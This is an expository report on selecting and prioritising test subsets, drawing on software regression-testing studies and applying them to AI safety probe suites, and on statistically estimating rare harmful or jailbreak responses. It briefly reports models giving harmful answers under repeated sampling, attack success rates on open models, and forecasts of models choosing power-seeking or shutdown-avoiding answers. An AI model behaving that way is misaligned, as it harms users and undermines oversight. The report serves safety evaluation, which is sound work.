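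According to Yoo and Harman, McMaster and Memon proposed a way to estimate this risk for a known fault. For each requirement, they compute the share of the tests covering it that also detect the fault. They take the highest share as the chance that the reduced suite still detects the fault. One of the two tests that cover function 5 detects the crash, so the estimate is 50%. This estimate is right for the greedy method but too optimistic for the three-test suite.

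Other researchers deliberately keep some redundancy. Jeffrey and Gupta keep a test that looks redundant by one criterion if it still adds something by another. If the second criterion were that every kind of order must appear in some test, t5 would stay because it has the only empty order. Their suites were larger but detected more faults than suites minimized by a single criterion. Black and colleagues instead used each test's record of finding faults, and maximized

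αo₁ + (1 − α)o₂

where o₁ measures coverage, o₂ measures past fault detection, and α is a weight that the tester chooses. A record of past faults helps only if future faults resemble them.

Extra tests can also help developers find the cause of a failure. Yu and colleagues found that heavy reduction tends to make faults harder to locate, while methods that keep more redundancy have a negligible effect. An engineer fixing a model may face a similar problem, because one failed probe reveals less about what triggers the behaviour than ten related ones.

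### Measuring a test order

The standard measure for prioritization is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). It is higher when the tests find faults earlier:

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of faults, and TFᵢ is the position of the first test that detects fault i.

Suppose there are five tests and two faults, and the first test detects one fault and the third detects the other. APFD is then 1 − (1 + 3)/10 + 1/10 = 0.7. If the order is reversed, these tests come fifth and third, and APFD falls to 1 − (5 + 3)/10 + 1/10 = 0.3. A tester who stops after three tests finds both faults in the original order but only one in the reversed order, while a tester who runs all five finds both in either order.

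Calculating APFD requires a list of known faults, so a tester has to use old faults and hope that the test order suits new ones. Using it also means assuming that all tests take the same resources to run and that all faults are equally serious. Both assumptions could be badly wrong for safety probes. A scripted conversation with an agent takes far more resources than a single prompt, and helping with a weapon is more serious than replying rudely.

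### An early disagreement about the loss

The first large studies of minimization reached opposite conclusions. *Effect of test set minimization on fault detection effectiveness* (Wong, Horgan and colleagues, 1998) found "little or no reduction" in fault detection when test suites shrank but coverage stayed constant. The study used ten common Unix programs, randomly generated tests, and faults planted by the researchers.

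Much of this evidence is weak, judging by the figures in Yoo and Harman's survey. Suites that covered 50–55% of the code shrank by only 1.2%, so their loss of fault detection was almost bound to be zero. The suites with 90–95% coverage are a better test because they shrank by 44%, and they detected only 1.45% fewer faults.

A follow-up by Wong, Horgan, London and Pasquini, *Test set size minimization and fault detection effectiveness*, used a larger European Space Agency program called *space*. The tests imitated real use, and the faults came from the development logs. The average loss in fault detection was below 7.3%.

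Rothermel and others then ran a similar experiment on the Siemens suite, a set of small C programs, and concluded that minimization can "severely" compromise fault detection. More than half of the 1,000 test suites lost over 50% of the faults they originally detected, and some lost all of them. *Empirical studies of test‐suite reduction* (Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues, 2002) extended this work by adding a random baseline and the *space* program. On *space*, suites reduced by HGS lost 8.9% of the faults on average, while random suites of the same size lost 18.1%.

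The two groups therefore got similar results when they studied the same program, so most of their disagreement must come from the programs, tests and faults they used rather than from minimization itself. Fault difficulty was one of several differences that Rothermel and colleagues suggested. In their study, fewer than a quarter of the tests detected each fault, while in Wong and colleagues' study only 41% of the faults were that hard to detect. Ten random tests will almost certainly detect a fault that half of all tests detect, but they have an 82% chance of missing one that only 2% of tests detect.

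How hard the faults were to detect can't be the whole explanation, because Wong and colleagues' reduced suites lost an average of only 0.39% of even the hardest group of faults. That average includes suites that minimization barely changed, but it is still far below 50%. Some of their tests also detected all or most of the faults, so a reduced suite that kept one of them lost little.

Redundancy probably also mattered a great deal. Rothermel and colleagues built suites containing many tests that added nothing to coverage. Minimization removes most such tests, including those like t5 that run already-covered code with an unusual input. Wong and colleagues' suites were smaller and had fewer redundant tests to remove.

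### Suites written by developers

Both groups relied mainly on synthetic tests. Zhang and colleagues instead used tests that developers had built up over time for 19 versions of four Java programs, ranging from 1,890 to 80,440 lines of code. They compared four minimization methods, including HGS and one that always finds the smallest suite.

Results differed greatly depending on what counted as a test and what the suite had to cover, but not significantly between reduction methods. The table gives averages for the exact reduction method. In Java, a method is a named block of code, much like a function, and a test class is a group of test methods. Mutants are copies of a program, each with one small automatic change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus sign.

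| Unit the tester can remove | Suite must still cover every | Tests removed | Mutants missed | Hand-planted faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | Method | 66% | 5.1% | 12.8% |
| Test method | Statement | 45% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Test class | Method | 22% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Test class | Statement | 12% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Test suite reduction worked better with small units and a detailed coverage rule. Removing single test methods while still covering every statement cut twice as many tests as removing whole test classes while still covering every method, and it missed fewer faults.

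These losses are closer to Wong and colleagues' results than to Rothermel and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the kind of test suite is one reason. The Siemens programs had hundreds or thousands of tests for 138 to 516 lines of code, so many tests must have run the same lines with different inputs. Developers' tests often check separate small parts of a large program, and fewer overlap.

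Some reduced suites lost much more fault detection than the averages suggest. On one version of JMeter, a load-testing tool, a reduced suite chosen to cover every statement was 49% smaller than the full suite but missed a third of the hand-planted faults that the full suite detected. Each version had at most 29 planted faults, so one or two misses could change its result a lot. Results were steadier with mutants, but minimization also looked safer than it did with hand-planted faults.

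### What happened with real failures

In *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution* (2018), Shi, Gyori and colleagues tested minimization on failures that had occurred in normal development. They used 32 open-source Java projects that automatically built and tested their code after changes. They analyzed 1,478 builds with failed tests, out of 27,461 builds in total.

For each project, they went back to earlier versions on which every test had passed and computed reduced suites with four greedy-style methods, at 321 points in all. They then checked the logs of later failed builds to see which failing tests the reduced suites would have included. Tests that developers added after the reduction stayed in the suite.

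Suites that preserved line coverage kept 51.9% of the tests on average. Shi and colleagues checked these suites on mutants at the time of reduction, which is the usual standard, and found that they missed only 2.7% of the mutants that the full suites detected.

On real failures, the reduced suites missed far more. How much more depends on what counts as a miss, because one fault can make many tests fail and one build can contain several faults. In the project vraptor4, for example, minimization would at one point have kept 334 of 753 tests. One later build had a single failing test, which minimization would have removed, so the build would have passed despite the fault. Another build had nine failing tests, of which minimization would have kept one. Shi and colleagues inspected that build and found that all nine failures had the same cause, which the developers had fixed by changing one line.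 Any one of the nine failures would probably have led the developers to the cause.

Shi and colleagues couldn't inspect every build by hand, so they used four rules for linking failures to faults. The most lenient rule attributes all the failures in a build to one fault, and the strictest attributes each failure to a different fault. Of the other two, one treats failing tests in the same package (a folder of related code) as detecting the same faults, and the other does this for failing tests in the same class. They also tried suites that had to detect every mutant the full suite detected.

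| Rule | A failed build counts as missed if the reduced suite | Suites preserving coverage | Suites preserving mutant detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | dropped every failing test | 21.3–26.1% | 10.5–13.1% |
| By package | dropped a failing test and kept none from its package | 22.8–27.4% | 12.0–14.7% |
| By class | dropped a failing test and kept none from its class | 28.9–30.6% | 12.8–15.5% |
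| Strict | dropped any failing test | 45.2–52.2% | 34.3–36.2% |

The ranges cover the four methods. The lenient figures are the most alarming, because the reduced suite would have shown no failure in those builds. The strict figures overstate the harm whenever several failures share a cause. On vraptor4, the loss was 75.2% under the strict rule and 2.2% under each of the other three.

All the figures in the table leave out builds in which only newly added tests failed. Those builds can't show any loss from minimization, and counting them lowers the smallest average to 9.5%. On vraptor4, about a third of all failed builds seem to have been caught only by tests written after the reduction.

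The 2.7% is a share of mutants and the 21–26% is a share of failed builds, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the real losses were probably so much larger because few tests detected each fault. In half of the projects, failed builds averaged fewer than five failing tests, while the suites averaged 175 tests. If only one test detects a fault, a random 52% of the tests will miss it 48% of the time. Shi and colleagues did not include random suites, so their results don't show how much better than chance the coverage rule was. Suites that preserved mutant detection missed about half as many failed builds on the lenient count, but they also kept more tests (61.1%), which must explain some of the improvement.

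### Predicting the loss in advance

Developers would find a large loss easier to accept if they knew about it beforehand. Shi and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of a reduced suite predicted how many failed builds it would later miss. They used R², the share of the variation in missed failed builds that a straight-line prediction explains, and wanted a value above 0.7.

The share of tests kept predicted the strict loss with an R² of 0.45 and the other losses with an R² of at most 0.23. The loss on mutants was a weaker predictor, with an R² of 0.25 for the strict loss and at most 0.03 for the others. Combining the two measures barely improved the predictions. Mutant scores are therefore almost no help in judging which of two reduced suites will miss more failed builds.

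Some of the same researchers had earlier measured the loss on mutants again in later versions and found that it stayed roughly the same, which suggested that the effects of minimization were predictable. The real failures showed that this measure, though stable, didn't track what developers needed to know.

The best predictor of a reduced suite's future loss was its past loss. Shi and colleagues divided the failed builds after each reduction into an earlier and a later half, and used the loss in the earlier half to predict the loss in the later one. The R² was at most 0.57 for coverage-based suites, which was better than for the other measures but still below the target. On two projects, suites with greater loss in the earlier half did better in the later half.

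The loss also didn't consistently grow with time. As the software moved further from the version used for the reduction, the strict loss rose in 11 projects, fell in nine and stayed level in eight. The other four had too few failures to show a trend. These data therefore give no clear basis for a rule such as "go back to the full suite after 100 builds".

A more hopeful result was that about 20% of the original tests would have been enough to catch every failure, because the rest never failed in any later build. Nobody could have picked those tests in advance without knowing the future failures. But the result shows that the suites with half of the original tests were large enough, and missed failures because they contained the wrong tests.

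These results have some limits. The developers in the study always had the full suites. With reduced suites, they might have written different tests or noticed failures in other ways. A few projects also had tests that fail unpredictably, although Shi and colleagues doubt that these changed the main findings.

Some more recent methods select tests by similarity instead of coverage. ATM, a method for Java programs, turns the code of each test into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and searches for a set of tests whose trees differ from each other. On 661 faulty versions from 16 projects, it detected 82% of the faults on average while keeping half of the tests. FAST-R, a faster method based on text similarity, detected 61%, and random suites detected 52%. The random result suggests that most of these faults could each be detected by only one test, because a random half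 of the suite would catch 75% of faults that two tests detect. ATM's search took 1.1 to 4.3 hours per version, so it makes sense only for a suite that developers will run many times.

### What carries over to safety probes

None of these studies involved language models, so applying their findings to safety probes is an inference. The lesson most likely to carry over is that a subset that does well when testers choose it may still miss many failures later. Measuring a probe subset's rank correlation on models much like the source models resembles checking a reduced test suite on mutants of the current version. Both checks take little effort and give reassuring numbers, but neither uses the failures that future versions or models will have.

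The software measure can give a very different result from the rank correlation. In the earlier example with four models and ten probes, the subset {3, 5, 7} ranked all four models correctly. Shi and colleagues' rules can be applied to this example by treating each model as a failed build. On the lenient count, the subset misses one model in four, a loss of 25%, because model A fails only probe 10, which is not in the subset. Counting by kind of behaviour also gives 25%, because the other three models fail only by helping with fraud, and the subset detects this in each of them. On the strict count, the loss is 100%, because the subset misses at least one failure in every model.

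The rule by kind of behaviour probably suits safety best. The lenient rule counts a model as caught if it fails any probe in the subset, which is easy to satisfy when most models fail something. The strict rule penalizes a subset for leaving out near-duplicates. To apply the rule by kind of behaviour, though, testers must decide which probes reveal the same failure mode. Software testers used packages and classes as rough stand-ins, and safety testers could use a suite's hazard categories, though one category may contain several failure modes.

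As with tests t3 and t5, two probes can look redundant because every source model gives the same results on both, yet a new model may fail only one of them. Any rule that removes duplicates can discard the probe that the new model would fail, and no one can detect this from the source models' results. Keeping some redundant probes based on a second criterion, such as the wording of the prompts, might reduce the risk.

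Safety testers can also use Shi and colleagues' best predictor if they have full results for a series of past models. They can choose a subset using the older models, then count the failure modes it misses in the newer ones. The study's results suggest that this count would be more informative than agreement on current models, but not a reliable forecast.

The comparison is weaker in another respect, because most software tests give the same result every time they run on the same code, while a language model may answer a prompt safely once and unsafely the next time. A second, nearly identical probe gives the model another chance to fail, so redundant probes are more valuable than redundant software tests. Because answers vary, a single run of the full suite is also not a firm standard for judging what a subset missed.

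Language models also have no close equivalent of code coverage. A coverage tool records exactly which lines a test ran, whereas active neurons are only a rough guide to which behaviour a probe tested. This is the biggest problem for selection. A developer who edits ten lines of code can find the tests that run them, but retraining can change every weight in a model, and no tool can list the probes it might affect. Selection may still be useful when only the system around the model changes. For example, if a developer gives an agent access to email, it makes sense to run the probes that involve email.

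Yoo and Harman describe special cases in which a tester can prove that a removed test could not have found a fault, for instance when part of the system is known to be free of faults. Such proofs require an exact description of how the program works, which nobody has for a large language model.

Developers also use regression tests to check one version of a program, and normally have to fix every failure, whereas a vulnerability ranking compares many models, and missing a few failures rarely changes their order. The software results are therefore relevant to listing a model's failure modes, but they don't cast doubt on the high rank correlations that researchers found on safety suites.

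The software figures also don't predict how much a subset of probes would miss. A model that fails on 30% of a suite will show some failures in almost any subset. A model that fails on only a handful of probes out of a thousand, as many do on the Anthropic Red Team suite, is more like a failed build with one or two failing tests. In both cases, the result depends on whether the subset includes the few that fail.

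Prioritization may be the easiest of the three methods to borrow, because it doesn't require code coverage or deleting any probes. A tester could first run the probes that revealed the most distinct failure modes in past models, stop when the budget runs out, and run the omitted probes in rotation later. An adaptive test also orders the probes, but to measure overall ability rather than to find failures. To choose an order that finds failures early, the tester could compute APFD on past models, with TFᵢ as the position of the first probe that reveals failure mode i.

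## Rare failures and what repeated sampling reveals

A subset can miss a failure for two reasons. It may contain none of the few probes that reveal the failure, or it may contain one but the model happens to respond safely when the tester runs it. Running the same subset again helps only in the second case. Most suites record one response per probe, so a tester can't tell from the results whether a model always fails a probe or fails it one time in fifty.

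### When few probes reveal the failure

Suppose m of a suite's N probes reveal a failure every time, and a tester draws k probes at random. The subset misses the failure if all m of those probes are among the ones left out. For m = 3, N = 1,000 and k = 50, the chance of that is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × (948/998) = 0.857

A random 50-probe subset therefore misses the failure about 86% of the time. In general, the chance of a miss is roughly (1 − k/N)^m.

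| Probes in 1,000 that reveal the failure | Missed by 50 random probes | Missed by 200 random probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 30 | 21% | 0.1% |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one of three such probes, the tester would need to sample 631 of the 1,000. The chance of missing the failure is about the same in a larger suite if the failure is equally common there. If 30 probes in a suite of 10,000 reveal the failure, a random sample of 50 also misses it 86% of the time.

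Drawing equal numbers from each category helps only if the failure belongs to a small category. Suppose the suite has ten categories, one with 10 probes and nine with 110 each, and the tester draws five probes from each. The chance of missing all three revealing probes falls to 8% if they are in the small category, but is 87% if they are in one of the large ones.

These figures apply only to random draws, since a rule such as DISCO's may never select a probe that only one source model fails.

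### When a probe reveals the failure only sometimes

Responses vary because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that one sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. If this probability is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n attempts is

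1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure has probability p = 0.0001 on each attempt, 100 attempts have a 1% chance of showing it at least once, 10,000 have a 63% chance, and about 30,000 have a 95% chance. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that there is on average one failure per 1/p attempts, which is 10,000 here. A tester who makes 10,000 attempts still has a 37% chance of seeing none.

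The same formula gives an upper limit on p when n attempts produce no failures. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the value of p at which n attempts would produce no failures 5% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 attempts without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below 0.03%. After 100, the limit is 3%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.6% for zero failures in 100 because it uses a two-sided interval that leaves 2.5% at each end.

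The rule of three also works for probes drawn at random and run once each. If 50 probes from a large suite produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate on the suite is below about 6%. This is not enough to show that the model meets a regulator's 5% limit.

Both formulas require independent attempts. In one of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt a hundred times for each request, with the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. They discovered that this amounted to repeating a single attempt, and they recommend counting the distinct responses that the attempts produce.

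Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of safe responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^n, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in 100 attempts and is almost certain to produce one in 10,000. A tester who reports "at least one failure" after that many attempts should have someone read the flagged responses.

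### Ten thousand responses per prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much harmful behavior goes undetected when a model is judged on one response per request. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests, with no attack technique added, to five small open models. For each request, they generated one response by choosing the most likely word at every step, then sampled 10,000 more. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful response.

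| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one response per request, the last four models failed on five, five, three and one of the requests, too few failures to rank them. After 10,000 responses, their results differ widely.

Some of these failures could be false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would produce a false failure on 63% of the requests. But it flagged any responses on only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its errors are spread evenly over requests, it wrongly flags at most about two of that model's safe responses in 100,000. The high figures for the two Llama models and Qwen are therefore probably mostly real, unless the judge makes many more mistakes on their responses.

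More attempts can also change the order of the models. With few attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 attempts it had done so for more. Suppose, for example, that one model always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 0.1% chance of failing on each of half the prompts. With one attempt per prompt, their expected failure rates are 2% and 0.05%. After 1,000 attempts, the first model has still failed on only 2% of prompts, while the second has failed at least once on about 32%. A vulnerability ranking therefore needs a stated number of attempts, and a subset that reproduces the single-attempt ranking may not reproduce the ranking that matters against a persistent attacker.

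Wording matters at least as much as repetition. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Probes that look like duplicates can differ greatly in how likely they are to reveal the same failure, which is another reason to be careful about removing probes that seem redundant.

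### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A deployed model may receive millions of times more prompts than any test suite contains. Jones and colleagues tried to use a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score,

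ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to the share they need, such as one prompt in 100,000.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. These are roughly the thresholds for the riskiest 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 prompts. A tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4, and a straight line in ψ means that each further tenfold increase does the same. The forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) for the riskiest of 100,000.

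This forecast is fragile when the sample is small. If the highest probability in the sample had been 10⁻³, the line through the same two points would give the riskiest of 100,000 prompts a probability of 18%. Fitting the line to all ten points makes the forecast less dependent on any one prompt, but ten points is still a small sample.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated prompts per substance. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, not of any harmful answer. They forecast three quantities:

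- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the deployment prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a set threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once.

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.00001 probability of eliciting a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

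The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample instead of a line to its top ten scores.

| Forecast | Prompts in the sample | Top-ten method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100, 500 or 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 1,000 | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

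In deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

The top-ten method underestimated the true risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. In a safety test, overestimating risk is usually better than underestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates can hide real failures, while overestimates can cause false alarms and waste auditing effort.

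A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku actually sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and counted any response that contained a key piece of information. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, much lower than 1.7, but there was less room for error because the elicitation probabilities had to be large enough to show up in a few hundred responses.

The forecasts also worked fairly well for a different kind of failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under up to 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer. The forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no sampled system prompt had raised that probability above one half.

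All these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A subset chosen to discriminate between models breaks this assumption because its prompts are not a random sample. Attackers who adapt to the model can also break it.

For ordinary users, the assumption may be reasonable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, generated new responses with the next model, and compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, mostly because the test software differed from the live system. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the experiment measured average rates, and the riskiest prompt in 100,000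 could change much more than an average does.

### Why simple forecasts from averages fail

When prompts differ in elicitation probability, putting the average into 1 − (1 − p)^n gives the wrong share of prompts that will have produced a failure after n attempts, so the average can't replace measuring each prompt separately. Suppose half the prompts have an elicitation probability of 20% and the other half never elicit the behaviour. The average is 10%, and the formula gives 88% after 20 attempts. The true figure is 49%, and it can never go above 50%.

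In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect by repeatedly attacking several leading models with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over all requests falls much more slowly, because some requests have tiny success probabilities and keep failing for thousands of attempts. Every request succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the attempts allowed, so its average did not show this slowdown.

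Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the differences between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. Its parameter α controls how many requests have success probabilities near zero. If a share A(n) of requests has succeeded at least once after n attempts, their forecast for a larger number N is

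A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%. When Feng and colleagues predicted the result of 1,000 attempts from 100, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this forecast on their own data, and it failed. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests on three models protected by the same defence. At least one attempt succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15% of the requests, but the fitted curve gave 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3%. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, all below the rates measured with 100. These forecasts must be too low, because more attempts can't undo a success.

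They blame the shape of the data. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail rarely did, and a single Beta curve can't represent both groups. This shows that a tester should check that a forecast reproduces the data behind it before trusting it for larger numbers of attempts. It doesn't refute Feng and colleagues' formula, since Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve differently and didn't tie the forecast to the measured result.

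The share of requests with at least one success is also noisy when successes are rare. On the model with the 15% result, only about 22 of 10,000 attempts had succeeded. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test, the success rate per attempt barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the share of requests with a success fell from 15% to 8%. That share depended heavily on whether successes happened to come from the same request.

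### Measuring small probabilities with fewer responses

Direct sampling requires far more responses as failures get rarer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million responses. Even at a large developer, replayed conversations can only measure failure rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a run of a million.

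One solution is importance sampling. The tester samples from a source where failures are more common, then reduces the weight of each failure to correct for this. If the source is 100 times as likely as the real model to produce a particular harmful response, that response counts as one hundredth of a failure.

Angell and colleagues used a deliberately less safe version of each model as the source. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and about 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Its smallest estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, are also far too small to confirm with 10,000 direct samples.

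Kim and colleagues used importance sampling to choose prompts. Their prompts were school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be varied to make about 100,000 versions of each, and they counted a failure only when most of a model's repeated answers were wrong. Failures clustered heavily. For one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. By learning where failures clustered and sampling more there, they needed up to 156 times fewer responses.

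On another problem, two models with accuracy above 99.9% failed 0.025% and 0.061% of the time. A test of 1,000 random versions would have found no failures in the first model 78% of the time and none in the second 54% of the time, so it would often have shown no difference. The method needs some failures to start from, though, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that had too few.

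A different approach splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often artificial prompts make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they found the length that a tenth of responses exceeded (878 tokens, or word fragments), then generated similar prompts that also exceeded it and found the length that a tenth of those exceeded, and so on. The chance of reaching 20,000 tokens came out as

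0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 responses. Direct sampling would have found only one or two such cases in that many. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but it needs a graded measure such as length, because a judge that only labels responses safe or unsafe provides no intermediate steps.

Eshra and colleagues also show how much the estimated probability of a rare failure depends on the prompts. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated chance of a highly repetitive answer was 5.0% with one set of artificial prompts and 0.09% with another. Neither figure is the model's true rate in everyday use.

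### More probes or more attempts?

With a fixed budget of responses, a tester who wants an accurate failure rate should usually run more probes instead of repeating the same ones. Repeated responses to one probe tend to agree, so each new one adds less information. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives the value of k responses to one prompt as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent responses, where ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, ten attempts are worth 1.8 independent responses and a hundred are worth less than two.

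For example, suppose a tester can collect 1,000 responses on a suite of 1,000 probes, the model's average failure rate is 10%, and ρ is 0.5. Three of the probes can elicit a rare failure of special interest, but the tester doesn't know which three. The last three columns of the table give the chance of seeing that failure at least once, for three values of the probability that a response to one of those probes shows it.

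| Plan | Standard error of failure rate | Found if p = 50% | Found if p = 10% | Found if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 probes, 1 attempt each | 0.7 points | 88% | 27% | 3.0% |
| 100 probes, 10 attempts each | 2.1 points | 27% | 18% | 2.8% |
| 10 probes, 100 attempts each | 6.7 points | 3% | 3% | 1.9% |

Running every probe once is best on every measure. But when p is 1%, the plans are almost equally bad, and we would need about 100 runs of the full suite to have a 95% chance of finding the failure. When p is 10%, one run of the full suite still misses the failure 73% of the time.

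Comparing models still requires many probes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which four models each answered 200 prompts eight times. The repeated responses reduce the noise from random generation but not the variation between prompts, so the models still need to answer the same prompts, as they do when a tester ranks two close models.

Once the tester has run every probe, rewording probes may be a better use of the remaining budget than repeating them. In an analysis of the MMLU benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in a model's score to the choice of questions. It recommends using all the available questions before varying the prompt wording. *Position* (2025) similarly recommends at least three phrasings per question and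 advises against repeatedly sampling each one. The large effect of rephrasing in Angell and colleagues' experiment suggests that this advice applies to safety probes too.

Testers need repeated attempts to estimate the elicitation probabilities themselves, for instance to make the forecasts that Jones and colleagues describe. Only the highest probabilities enter the forecast, so Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to have one.

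Repeating a probe can also take less computation than running a new one if the model can reuse its processing of a long prompt. In the setup that *How Low Can You Go* describes, this saves at most a third of the tokens. With ρ at 0.5, a second attempt then uses at least two-thirds as many tokens as the first but adds only a third as much information. Repeats could be more worthwhile for an agent test that takes an hour to set up and a minute to repeat.

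## New failure modes and changed test conditions

Repeating a probe can reveal only the failures that the probe can trigger. Testers design suites and choose subsets around the models, attacks and procedures they already know. If a new model fails in a different way, or the tester changes the procedure, both the subset and the full suite may give misleading results.

### What the subset loses and what the suite never had

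Suppose a fifth model, E, is added to the earlier example with four models and ten probes. E fails only probes 8 and 9, which the other four models passed. It also gives out people's private addresses, which no probe in the suite tests. The subset {3, 5, 7} gives E a failure rate of 0%, tied with A as the safest model, while the full suite gives it 20%, between A and B. Running the full suite reveals the failures on probes 8 and 9, but even repeated runs won't reveal the problem with addresses.

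Comparing a subset with its full suite measures only what is lost by shrinking the suite. If a model has ten failure modes, of which the suite reveals seven and the subset four, the comparison shows a loss of three out of seven. The subset actually misses six out of ten. None of the studies of probe subsets described so far measures how many failure modes the full suite misses. The nearest evidence comes from the vraptor4 software project, where the original full suite would have missed the failed builds that only newer tests seem to have caught.

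### Attacks that work on some models

An attack's success on earlier models can be a poor predictor of its success on a new one. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 known attacks on 15 open models with 1,239 harmful requests. One of the strongest attacks succeeded 73% of the time on average, compared with 44% for the requests alone. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it succeeded only 6% of the time, while a procedure that learned which attacks worked on that model reached 49%. A tester who chose the attack for its average success rate would have thought gpt-oss-20b much safer than it was.

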